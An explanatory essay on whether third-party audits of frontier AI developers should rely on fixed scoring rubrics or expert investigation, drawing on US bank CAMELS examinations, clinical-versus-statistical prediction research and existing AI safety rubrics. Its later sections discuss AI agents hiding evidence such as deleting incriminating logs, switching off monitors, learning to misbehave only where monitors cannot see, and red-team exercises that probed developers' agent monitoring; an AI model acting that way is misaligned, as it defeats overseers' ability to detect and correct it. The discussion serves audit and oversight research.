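# Checklists or expert judgment in third-party audits of frontier AI developers

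## What an audit of an AI developer involves, and where checklists and judgment enter

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer, people outside the company assess its safety claims and practices using information that the company does not make public. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build AI systems at or near the most capable that exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it trails the state of the art by no more than a year.

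Supporters of third-party audits disagree about how auditors should reach a verdict. Some would give every auditor the same criteria and rules for turning evidence into a grade. Others would hire experts and trust them to decide what matters. Inspection regimes in use nearly always mix the two, so much of the disagreement is about which parts of an audit to standardize and how strictly.

### What there is to audit

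An auditor usually starts from documents the developer wrote, such as its safety framework and risk reports. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. For example, it might describe a level of skill at helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company promises to have in place before it releases a model with that skill. A risk report is the developer's argument, with evidence, about the risks of its models. An auditor can check whether the company kept the commitments in its framework and whether the argument in the risk report is sound.

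Testing a single model is narrower than auditing its developer. A tester gives the model questions or tasks and records what it does. The results don't show who inside the company could steal a copy of the model, what staff do with unreleased models, or who is authorized to delay a launch when a test goes badly. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a result about one component as if it established the risk of the whole organization. They argue that risk arises from software, computing hardware and governance together, and that a model can do harm even if the company never offers it to customers. They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

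People use the word "audit" loosely. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) described how her team placed hundreds of assessment efforts on a scale from exploratory to specific. At the exploratory end, people examine a system with no fixed idea of what they will find. Further along, they work through a defined set of harms or study one harm in depth. At the specific end, they check one number or one true-or-false claim. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, belongs at the specific end because it prescribes a particular measure of bias. Bogen noted that this makes results easy to compare across organizations but is a poor way to discover new forms of discrimination.

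### Five decisions

Anyone who audits an AI developer has to answer five questions, deliberately or by default. Each answer can be written down before the audit begins or left to the assessor.

| Decision | Fixed in advance | Left to the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | A closed list of topics | Whatever looks worrying from the inside |
| What evidence to demand | A set list of documents and tests | Follow-up questions, interviews, new experiments |
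| How to grade each area | A numerical threshold, or yes or no | A view on whether the practice is good enough |
| How to combine the grades | A formula | An overall impression |
| What to publish | A standard template | Whatever the assessor thinks readers need |

There are many options between a fixed checklist and unrestricted judgment, including for deciding what to examine. US bank examiners, for example, work from lists of evaluation factors, but the current wording adds "but not limited to", so they may consider other factors. A proposal that regulators published in the Federal Register (2026) would remove those words. Examiners could still consider an unlisted factor in exceptional circumstances, or where business practices had changed, provided that it was critical to the assessment. They would have to document and explain it, which would let their superiors see how they had used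 their discretion.

Evidence is harder to specify beforehand. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic supplied nonpublic evidence through existing internal materials, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. A rulebook could have listed the internal materials but hardly the questions, which depend on what the reviewer has just read. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the reviewers used a draft of an internal review, five passages missing from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, puts even more weight on conversation. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up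 with frontier AI development?*, that giving an auditor a million documents achieves no more than giving them none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

Grading can sometimes be fixed in advance by a rule. If a model fails whenever it completes more than a certain share of hacking tasks, there is little to argue about once the tasks exist. But many criteria are expressed in words, and if nobody defines the key terms, the assessor has to decide what they mean. For example, the 2026 bank proposal would generally reserve poor management grades for cases where weak risk management results in "material financial risk" to the bank. *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all warned that the phrase's ambiguity would cause problems later.

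Combining the grades into an overall grade is a separate and easily overlooked decision. Two assessors can agree on the grade for every area of a company but disagree on the overall grade because one cares more about security and the other about how executives make decisions. A formula, such as taking the average or the lowest grade, removes that disagreement, but someone must first use judgment to choose the formula.

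The assessor may not control what is published. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Brundage and colleagues propose a standard structure for published reports, with headings for scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Each report would also state an assurance level, meaning the degree of confidence that the audit can support given its access and depth. The four proposed levels range from one where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to one where the auditor can rule out significant deception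 by the company.

Their proposal illustrates that the decisions can be made separately. They want a standardized process in which auditors choose their own methods, define their own metrics and change the scope as issues emerge.

### Checklists, discretion and error

"Checklist" can mean two different tools. One is a list of reminders, such as the one a surgical team reads before the first incision to make sure that it has the right patient and the right side of the body. The team still makes the medical decisions. The other is a scoring instrument, which converts answers into a result, such as a count of criteria met, a point total, or a pass or fail. An expert who would never let a formula grade a company may be happy to use a list of reminders. The argument over AI audits is mostly about scoring instruments, or more broadly about standardized instruments, which are fixed sets of criteria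 with set evidence requirements or scoring rules, meant to give the same result whoever applies them.

Expert judgment means a verdict in which the assessor chooses what to examine, how to weigh it and how to interpret it. Discretion is the assessor's freedom to depart from the result that fixed criteria would give. The main reason to allow it is that it lets assessors use soft information, which is evidence that is hard to put into numbers. For example, an interview might convince an examiner that the head of risk has never read the company's risk policy, which a spreadsheet would not show.

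The main worry about discretion is noise, meaning unwanted differences between the verdicts of assessors who face equivalent cases. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), a study of bank examiners since revised under the title *Weighted Noise*, takes an example from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book on noise. Two felons should each get five years in prison, but one gets three and the other gets seven. The average is correct even though both sentences are wrong. Bias is error that leans in one direction, as it would if both felons got seven years. A scoring rule that omits something important can be free of noise and still badly biased, since every assessor who applies it makes the same mistake.

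Capture occurs when money, career, dependence or familiarity shifts an assessor's conduct toward the interests of the organization being assessed. Chiodo gives the example of an auditor who gets a badge and a desk, enjoys Friday drinks with the staff, and then finds it difficult to criticize them.

### How a CAMELS examination works

US bank supervision has combined a standard rating form with wide examiner discretion for almost half a century. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which brings together federal and state bank regulators, introduced the rating system in 1979 and added a sixth component in 1996. The system is called CAMELS after its components: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then give the bank an overall "composite" rating on the same scale.

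Banks file financial reports every quarter, and examiners visit to check those reports and learn what the figures leave out. The rules of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and examines many state-chartered banks, require a full on-site examination every 12 months. A bank with less than $3 billion in assets can go 18 months if it has good ratings and meets several other conditions. Federal law empowers examiners to examine a bank's affairs thoroughly, and FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), a chapter of its examiners' manual, states that they must have access to all records and employees. If executives obstruct an examination, the examiners report the matter to their regional office.

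A lead examiner runs the visit with a team. They read internal documents, review the loan portfolio and meet the managers. For each component, they have a list of factors to consider and a description of each grade, and they have to decide which description fits the bank. Under the 2026 proposal, for example, a 3 for capital means a "less than satisfactory" level that does not fully support the bank's risks, while a 4 means a "deficient" level that may threaten its viability.

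Examiners then give the bank a composite grade, which the FDIC instructs them to explain to the bank as a qualitative evaluation and not a numerical average. They may give some components more weight than others depending on the bank's situation, may consider any factor that bears significantly on its overall condition, and must give "special consideration" to management. For example, according to Agarwal and colleagues, Silicon Valley Bank had a 3 for management and a 2 for each of the other five components before it collapsed in 2023. Its examiners gave it a composite of 3, although those grades average about 2.2, which rounds to a healthy 2.

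The lead examiner's ratings remain tentative until the regional director or a deputy approves them, and an examiner considering a rating of 3 or worse should generally talk to the regional office before telling the bank. The bank's directors and senior managers learn the ratings, but the bank may not disclose them without its regulator's written consent, except in very limited circumstances.

A bank with a composite rating of 1 or 2 is basically healthy. A 3 means it needs more supervision than normal, a 4 means failure is a distinct possibility, and a 5 means failure is highly probable. Of the 13,020 examinations that Agarwal and colleagues studied, from 1998 to early 2020, 11 percent ended in a 3 or worse. Ratings help to determine what a bank pays for deposit insurance, whether it can borrow from the Federal Reserve, and whether regulators will let it open branches or merge. A bank that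 the FDIC newly downgrades to 3 or worse gets a letter warning it against material expansion, and it needs the regional director's non-objection before any transaction that would materially change its balance sheet. In serious cases, regulators can issue cease-and-desist orders, remove senior managers or terminate the bank's deposit insurance.

On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026) announced the final version of the rating system's first comprehensive revision in 30 years. It keeps the basic structure and concentrates the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile. The draft in the Federal Register would have dropped the special consideration for management, partly because the regulators' analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that management had been the most influential component. The revision is a recommendation that each agency still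 has to adopt. Examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, will use the existing system until the agency does so (Newsroom America, *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*, 2026).

### Why people compare AI auditors to bank examiners

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. He cited as a precedent the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage and rejects the parallel because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

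Gyges is right about the difference in power, which matters a great deal for what happens after a bad verdict but less for how an assessor reaches one. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) breaks a supervisory rating down into public information, private information that examiners gather, and the examiner's judgment in weighing it all. An auditor's verdict on an AI developer has the same components.

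Bank regulators have also kept decades of confidential ratings, and many banks get a different lead examiner from one visit to the next, so researchers can estimate how much a rating depends on who gave it. They can then compare the ratings with how the banks' loans turned out. Nobody can do this yet for AI developers, because their audits are few and recent, and the worst outcomes these audits are meant to prevent will hopefully remain too rare to provide a track record.

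### The position in December 2026

Outside assessors now examine frontier developers using non-public information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, whose team has employee-like access, along with SecureBio and Accenture. It also mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. These arrangements rest largely on agreements with the developers and much less on legal duties. Brundage and colleagues found in January that access typically came through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They put the best current practice at the lowest of their four assurance levels. In September Krywko reported that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit entails. Auditors also lack a common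 scoring standard like the 1-to-5 scale that every bank examiner uses, so one auditor's verdict on a developer can't easily be compared with another auditor's verdict on a competitor.

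## The case for fixed criteria and scoring rules

People who favor fixed criteria think the first problem to fix is the lack of a common scoring standard. With such a standard, readers could rank developers and see when one has slipped, for example from a score of 60 last year to 50 this year.

A second team can also repeat the work by scoring the same evidence. If it gets a different total, the two teams can compare scores item by item to find where they differ. Two experts who disagree in their overall judgment of a company will find it harder to locate the source of the disagreement, because they may have looked at different evidence, weighed it differently or held the company to different standards.

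Fixed criteria are also quicker to teach, which matters because few people know enough to judge a frontier developer unaided. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that this scarcity limits who can credibly grade a safety framework. The big accounting firms have plenty of staff who can check whether a company follows its rules, but little knowledge of frontier AI, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). An accountant could soon learn to check whether a developer reviewed its list of threats every quarter, but would need much longer to learn to judge whether its latest model could help someone make a biological weapon.

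Finally, a company can contest an itemized score one item at a time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company that thinks a score is unfair can point to the sentence the researchers missed.

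Fixed scoring rules also let outsiders check the arithmetic, which they couldn't do if a grade were only an overall impression. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives OpenAI an overall score of 2.28 but lists the grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another. Each of the other eight companies gets the highest letter grade whose numerical value its score reaches, and a C+ is worth 2.3, so the C must be right.

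### Formulas against experts in psychology

The best evidence for scoring rules comes from psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. It compared clinical prediction, in which a professional studies a case and forms an opinion, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines facts about the case in the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both on questions such as whether students would get good grades, parolees would reoffend or psychiatric patients would recover. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

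In one of these studies, by Theodore Sarbin, counselors predicted the grades of freshmen at Minnesota after interviewing them and reading their test results and background forms. A formula that used only each student's high school rank and aptitude test score did at least as well.

A formula always gives the same result for the same facts, while people's judgments vary and give too much weight to vivid details that predict little. Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. But in a 1989 article in *Science*, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to override a formula do so too often.

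A formula needs weights, and statisticians usually get them by fitting the formula to past outcomes. AI audits have no record of outcomes to fit, but Dawes's 1979 article "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" suggests a way around the problem. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes called a model improper if its weights did not come from the best statistical fit, as when every fact counts equally.

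In one of his examples, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten facts about each, such as test scores and peer ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, averaged 0.33. Putting the ten facts on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. Even random weights averaged 0.51, as long as each fact counted in the right direction.

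So the designers of an AI rubric may not need to choose its weights with great care. They do need to know which facts to add up, and Dawes's work is less help with that. His ten facts were related to grades, and the data on grades confirmed it. Nobody has yet shown that developers with high scores on any AI safety rubric cause less harm than those with low scores.

In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published the largest test of Meehl's conclusion, a meta-analysis of 136 studies in medicine and psychology. Formulas and other mechanical rules were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and the clinicians in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest they were about equal. Experienced clinicians had no special advantage, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview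 data.

That last finding is a problem for auditors who rely on interviews, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems, because a clinician interviews a patient to predict the patient's behavior, while an auditor often wants a fact, such as who can delay a launch. In an earlier count of the same body of research, Grove and Meehl found that only eight of 136 studies clearly favored the clinicians. They attributed these eight to chance and to the clinicians having more information than the formula. An auditor inside a developer may also have far more information than any rubric captures, and bank examiners, who are in a similar position, do beat a simple algorithm.

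The psychological evidence for formulas is most persuasive when it comes to combining the grades for separate areas. A company could let experts grade its security and testing as they see fit, then use a formula to calculate the overall grade.

### The instruments that exist for AI developers

Several instruments exist for grading AI developers, and they differ widely in how much they leave to the scorer's judgment. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, maintains public ratings of developers' safety frameworks, and its staff produced most of the work by Stelling and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how organizations manage AI, and a company can hire an accredited firm to certify that it conforms. In a compliance review, an outside firm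 checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

| Instrument | Criteria | Scale | Who scores | Latest results | Data on agreement between scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and colleagues' rubric | 7, with 21 indicators | A to F for each criterion | Surveyed experts, a panel or auditors | Invented examples only | None |
| SaferAI's criteria, as used by Stelling and colleagues | 65, weighted | 0 to 100% | Four researchers | From 34% (Anthropic) to 8% (Cohere) | No figure, and the scorers settled most differences before publishing |
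| Future of Life Institute's index | 37 indicators in six domains | A+ to F for each domain | Seven outside experts | From C+ (Anthropic) to F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) | None, and individual grades are confidential |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management requirements and 38 listed controls | Certified or not | Accredited certification firms | Anthropic certified in January 2025 | None on a certificate |
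| Compliance review, as described by Homewood and colleagues | As many as the developer's commitments require | Yes or no, or five levels | Accounting, AI evaluation or other outside firms | None reported | None |

The rubric by Alaga and colleagues asks broad questions, such as how likely a framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it, and how likely the company is to follow it. They suggest surveying independent experts on these questions, ideally more than 20, or running a Delphi study, in which experts read each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them and then revise their grades. Auditors with confidential access could also use the rubric. Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade because their seven criteria aren't equally important. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not be praiseworthy even if it had an A for everything else.

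SaferAI's method is closer to a formula. Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four dimensions: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent on these, which average to its overall score of 34 percent. OpenAI came next with 33 percent, and the median company scored 18 percent.

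Because every company was scored on the same criteria, the researchers could also calculate that a company copying the best existing practice on each one would score 54 percent, three times the median. That makes it hard for a company that scored 18 percent to argue that nobody could do better. The scores date quickly, however. Anthropic's score, for example, is for version 2.2 of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

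The Future of Life Institute sets the evidence and the method for combining grades, but leaves the grading to its reviewers. Its staff gather material on each indicator, which for the July 2026 edition of its index included benchmark results, news reports, company policies and answers to a 35-question survey. The reviewers then grade whole domains, weighting the indicators as they think best, and the institute averages their grades. It kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, and six of the seven reviewers had served before, which makes it easier to compare results over time. Anthropic also came first with a C+ in the previous July's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and OpenAI came second and Google DeepMind third in both July editions.

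The main argument for fixed criteria is that the result won't depend on who applies them, but the last column of the table is empty because none of these instruments comes with a figure to prove it. This is a real weakness in the case for them. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, one researcher scored three of the dimensions first and a second researcher scored governance. Two others then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until disagreements were minimal. That is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it doesn't show whether two researchers scoring the same framework independently would have agreed. Readers also can't tell from the Future of Life Institute's averages whether seven reviewers all thought a company deserved a C or some wanted an A and others an F. Agreement would be easy to measure. Alaga and colleagues suggest that anyone who surveys experts with their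 rubric could report the spread of grades on each criterion.

Rankings from different instruments can at least be compared. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues explain that their criteria reward explicit written commitments, of which Meta has more, while other assessments also count work such as safety research. Standardization reduces the scorer's influence but increases that of whoever writes the criteria, so two sets of fixed criteria can rank the same companies differently even when each is applied faithfully.

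### Scoring one criterion

One of SaferAI's 65 criteria reads: "Risk tolerance is at least qualitatively defined for all risks." Risk tolerance means the most risk that a company is willing to accept. According to the checklist under this criterion, the framework should state a tolerance clearly and explicitly for each type of risk, though one tolerance may serve for several. It may be a described scenario, or a quantity such as economic damage for cyberattacks and deaths for biological weapons. The scorer then chooses from seven levels:

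| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partially addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive and mature |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each type of risk that OpenAI tracks, it also describes the capabilities that would make such harm more likely and call for stronger safeguards. This was still the published version when the Future of Life Institute gathered its evidence in June 2026, but OpenAI was rewriting it by August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

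OpenAI's framework rules out the lowest scores because it gives definite figures for the kinds of harm in the checklist's examples. The top scores look too generous, because OpenAI defines how bad a severe harm would be but never says how much risk of one it would accept. The best fit is 50 percent, which is also what OpenAI got for a nearly identical criterion in *Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, a Future of Life Institute score sheet from July 2025.

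A scorer has to make at least three judgments to reach a percentage. The first is whether a definition of severe harm counts as a risk tolerance. A strict scorer would say no and give 25 percent. A lenient one could answer that two other criteria on the same score sheet already cover probabilities, so OpenAI shouldn't lose marks twice for omitting them. The second is whether "all risks" means only the risks OpenAI chose to track or also includes others, such as large-scale manipulation, which SaferAI suggests in its list but OpenAI doesn't track. Scorers who agree on both points may still disagree about whether the remaining gap is "important" (50 percent) or "minor" (75 percent).

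Some frameworks are easier to score. Google DeepMind's, updated in April 2026, distinguishes severe harm from significant harm but, according to the Future of Life Institute, doesn't describe either in detail. Scorers could disagree over whether that deserves 10 or 25 percent, but hardly anyone would give it 75. The criterion can distinguish a framework with figures from one without them, even if it can't determine either one's exact score.

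A single disputed score also makes little difference to the total. On the weights in the 2025 sheet, this criterion is one third of a group that counts for 80 percent of the section on tolerance. That section is 35 percent of risk analysis, which is a quarter of the whole:

1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.023

Raising OpenAI from 50 to 75 percent would therefore add about 0.6 percentage points to its overall score. If scorers are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, their errors will largely cancel out over 65 criteria. A scorer who reads every criterion strictly is a bigger problem, especially if different people score different companies.

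Changes to the score sheet can also distort comparisons over time. In July 2025 the criterion required a tolerance for "most" risks, but by the time of the study by Stelling and colleagues it said "all". An unchanged framework that sets a tolerance for three out of four types of risk could therefore lose marks. Supporters of fixed criteria can answer that the edit is public and that anyone can rescore the old frameworks under the new wording. An expert's private standard can become stricter without anyone noticing, including the expert.

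### Do these instruments only grade documents?

A common objection is that rubrics reward companies for writing well about safety. Stelling and colleagues themselves cite the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them. A company with careful engineers but a vague framework gets a lower score than it deserves. Stelling and colleagues also concede that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A developer could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would reach it before doing harm.

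The Future of Life Institute looks at evidence beyond frameworks, such as safety benchmarks and reported incidents, but it still depends mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies returned its 2026 survey. The institute doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose enough about it.

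Stelling and colleagues reply that public commitments are worth grading for their own sake, since outsiders can hold a company only to what it has put in writing. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply frameworks that meet set criteria. A regulator cannot enforce a statement like "we may consider pausing", so the researchers score it below "we will pause". They consider the legal exposure created by a firm promise to be part of a framework's purpose, though companies may dislike it.

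This is a good defense of grading documents, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what happens inside the company. For that, supporters of fixed criteria propose giving the checklist to someone with inside access. Homewood and colleagues explain how this would work for a developer that has promised to keep its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use, accurate after release. The company or a contractor first turns this promise into specific controls, such as naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls and marks each one yes or no. Interviews, internal messages and system logs can serve as evidence, so a well-written policy that nobody follows should fail.

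For commitments that are harder to break down, Homewood and colleagues describe a scale of five levels of maturity. A company that has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities is at level 1 if it makes few or no forecasts. It reaches level 3, the usual target, when it forecasts consistently and its managers use the results to prepare. At level 5, its forecasts are consistently as good as those of the best human forecasters, and the reviewer can recalculate the accuracy scores.

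A compliance review is limited because the criteria come from the developer, so a company that promises very little can pass easily while a safer one that promises a great deal fails. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, in which reviewers would judge whether the framework is good enough. Even compliance is hard to review when promises are vague. For example, Anthropic's 2025 framework said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, wording it could hardly violate. Homewood and colleagues recommend stating when the company must consult experts and having reviewers list any commitments too vague to test.

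ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar limitation. The certifier checks that the company has a system for managing AI risks and follows it. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can leave out listed controls if it justifies the omission. A certificate is therefore good evidence of orderly management but weak evidence that a particular model is safe.

An auditor could use a rubric like SaferAI's to judge whether a developer has promised enough, and a compliance review to check whether it keeps its promises. Using both would meet most of the objection about documents, although companies could still write their promises to suit the rubric. It would not show whether a danger threshold is in the right place, because judging that requires understanding what the model can do and how it might cause harm.

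## The case for expert investigation

People who favor expert investigation think nobody yet knows how to turn the most important questions about a frontier developer into criteria. These questions include where to set a danger threshold and whether the company's own models would work against it if they got the chance. To answer them, an auditor has to follow up whatever looks odd, as a researcher or a detective would.

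Ajeya Cotra, who works on risk assessment at METR, made this case in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, in September 2026. Her concern is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. She wrote after a wave of incidents in which AI systems had misbehaved, when much of the industry was discussing how outsiders could verify promises to slow down, evaluate safety cases and audit compliance with safety policies. Cotra thinks these jobs are valuable but that something else has to come first.

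### Cotra's argument

Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The science of loss-of-control risk is young, and it has no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control.
2. Developers' claims about this risk are too vague and incomplete for outsiders to verify or refute.
3. Nobody can work out good safety standards without a shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works.
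4. So the most urgent task is to produce much more evidence on those questions, and outsiders should help by investigating as scientists do.

In support of the first premise, Cotra points out that developers report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend. It is hard to tell from the score whether a model did well only because its training taught it to pass that kind of test. It is also hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that do AI research might suddenly produce far more dangerous successors.

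The second premise is about how precise developers' claims are. A single log entry could disprove a company's claim that none of its AI agents switched off a monitor between April and June, but no single fact could disprove a claim that its models pose little risk of sabotage. Cotra thinks developers' claims about loss of control are mostly of the vaguer kind, and that no company has published a set of claims covering all the important questions.

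This premise is true of claims about risk but not of everything developers promise. A compliance review can check many of their commitments, though a company could keep all of them and still be wrong about its models. Some claims seem checkable but still require judgment, such as whether a model has crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded only that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed it, even though the reviewers had extensive access to private data.

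Cotra expects that a lasting reduction in the risk will probably take shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. Until there are solid standards to audit against, she wants investigators to form hypotheses about a developer's models and practices, work out what evidence they would see if each were true, and find inventive ways to look for it.

*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* similarly recommends that companies themselves publish reports that compile the evidence on catastrophic risk and discuss the biggest problems with their own processes. Because a safety case argues for a conclusion chosen in advance, a reviewer who only checks the argument may never look at what it leaves out.

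### Open evidence instead of opaque verdicts

Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, so that readers can judge for themselves what it means. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie about what they saw.

One benefit of expert investigation is that companies would learn from each other. Before they can agree on standards, they need to know what their competitors do in enough detail to try it on their own systems. Sharing such details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult, so researchers at AI companies learn mostly from what others publish, which is seldom detailed enough.

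Publication would also let outside scientists, who now know far too little to take part effectively, join the discussion of standards. They would bring fresh ideas and different incentives, because a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone but they gain much less than company employees do from faster progress. Cotra expects that standards would strike a very different balance between safety and speed if these scientists helped write them.

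The last benefit is the most directly relevant to audits. Hardly anyone can judge the quality of an investigation from an overall verdict alone. If evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can see which ones are competent, and a company gains less by hiring a friendly one.

Investigators may not be able to publish all their evidence. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. In an earlier essay, *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), Cotra complains that evaluators have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. She also concedes that evaluators themselves fall short of full transparency. When METR investigated a 2026 breach involving misbehaving OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, a company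 that hosts AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks that a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can.

Readers may struggle to judge an expert investigation because they can't see what the investigators chose to leave out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies could redact non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called "a subjective judgment call".

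### What METR proposes to investigate

In October 2026, METR proposed a way for developers to work with it on producing and sharing evidence about loss of control. METR had stated in its *Progress Report* (2025) that its aim was comprehensive assessments of near-term risk across the whole industry. The newer proposals, as METR outlines them, address narrower questions about what happens inside a developer. The last column below gives examples of what an investigator would have to work out to answer these questions.

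| Topic | What METR proposes to analyze | What the investigator must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The developer's internal incidents, and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment | Which incidents matter, and what else could explain them |
| Control | Whether the developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm | How an agent might slip past the monitors |
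| AI R&D acceleration | How much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company | How fast progress would have been without it |

A simple count of incidents could mislead auditors about a model's alignment. Suppose a developer trains its models to avoid whatever misbehavior its monitors catch, and the number of recorded incidents falls. The models may be behaving better, or they may have learned to misbehave only in ways the monitors don't catch. A scoring rule that rewarded low counts would give both cases the same score.

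Some of the work can be planned. In July METR published a framework for investigating AI misbehavior after an incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They would also need interviews with staff and either complete transcripts or the environments the agents had been working in. A developer could agree to all this before an incident.

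The main questions can also be set beforehand. METR wants investigators to ask whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for some behaviors and not others, encouraged the misbehavior. It also wants them to ask whether the misbehavior emerged suddenly and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

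The individual steps are much harder to prescribe. Suppose an agent finishes a task and deletes a log file. It might be hiding something, or its training might have rewarded it for leaving a tidy workspace. An investigator could rerun the task many times, with the log recording a broken rule in only half of the runs. If the agent deletes both kinds of log equally often, tidiness is the more likely explanation. If it mainly deletes the incriminating ones, the investigator should search the training data for episodes that rewarded concealment. A rulebook could require investigators to test rival explanations, but it couldn't specify the next step in advance, because that depends on the result of the first test.

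Investigators have already tried this approach on the control question. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, describes two three-week exercises in 2026. In one, a METR employee attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. In the other, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, attacked OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which a checklist of known weaknesses would have missed. Neither tested how much the results depended on who did the attacking, which would take a second team working separately on the same system.

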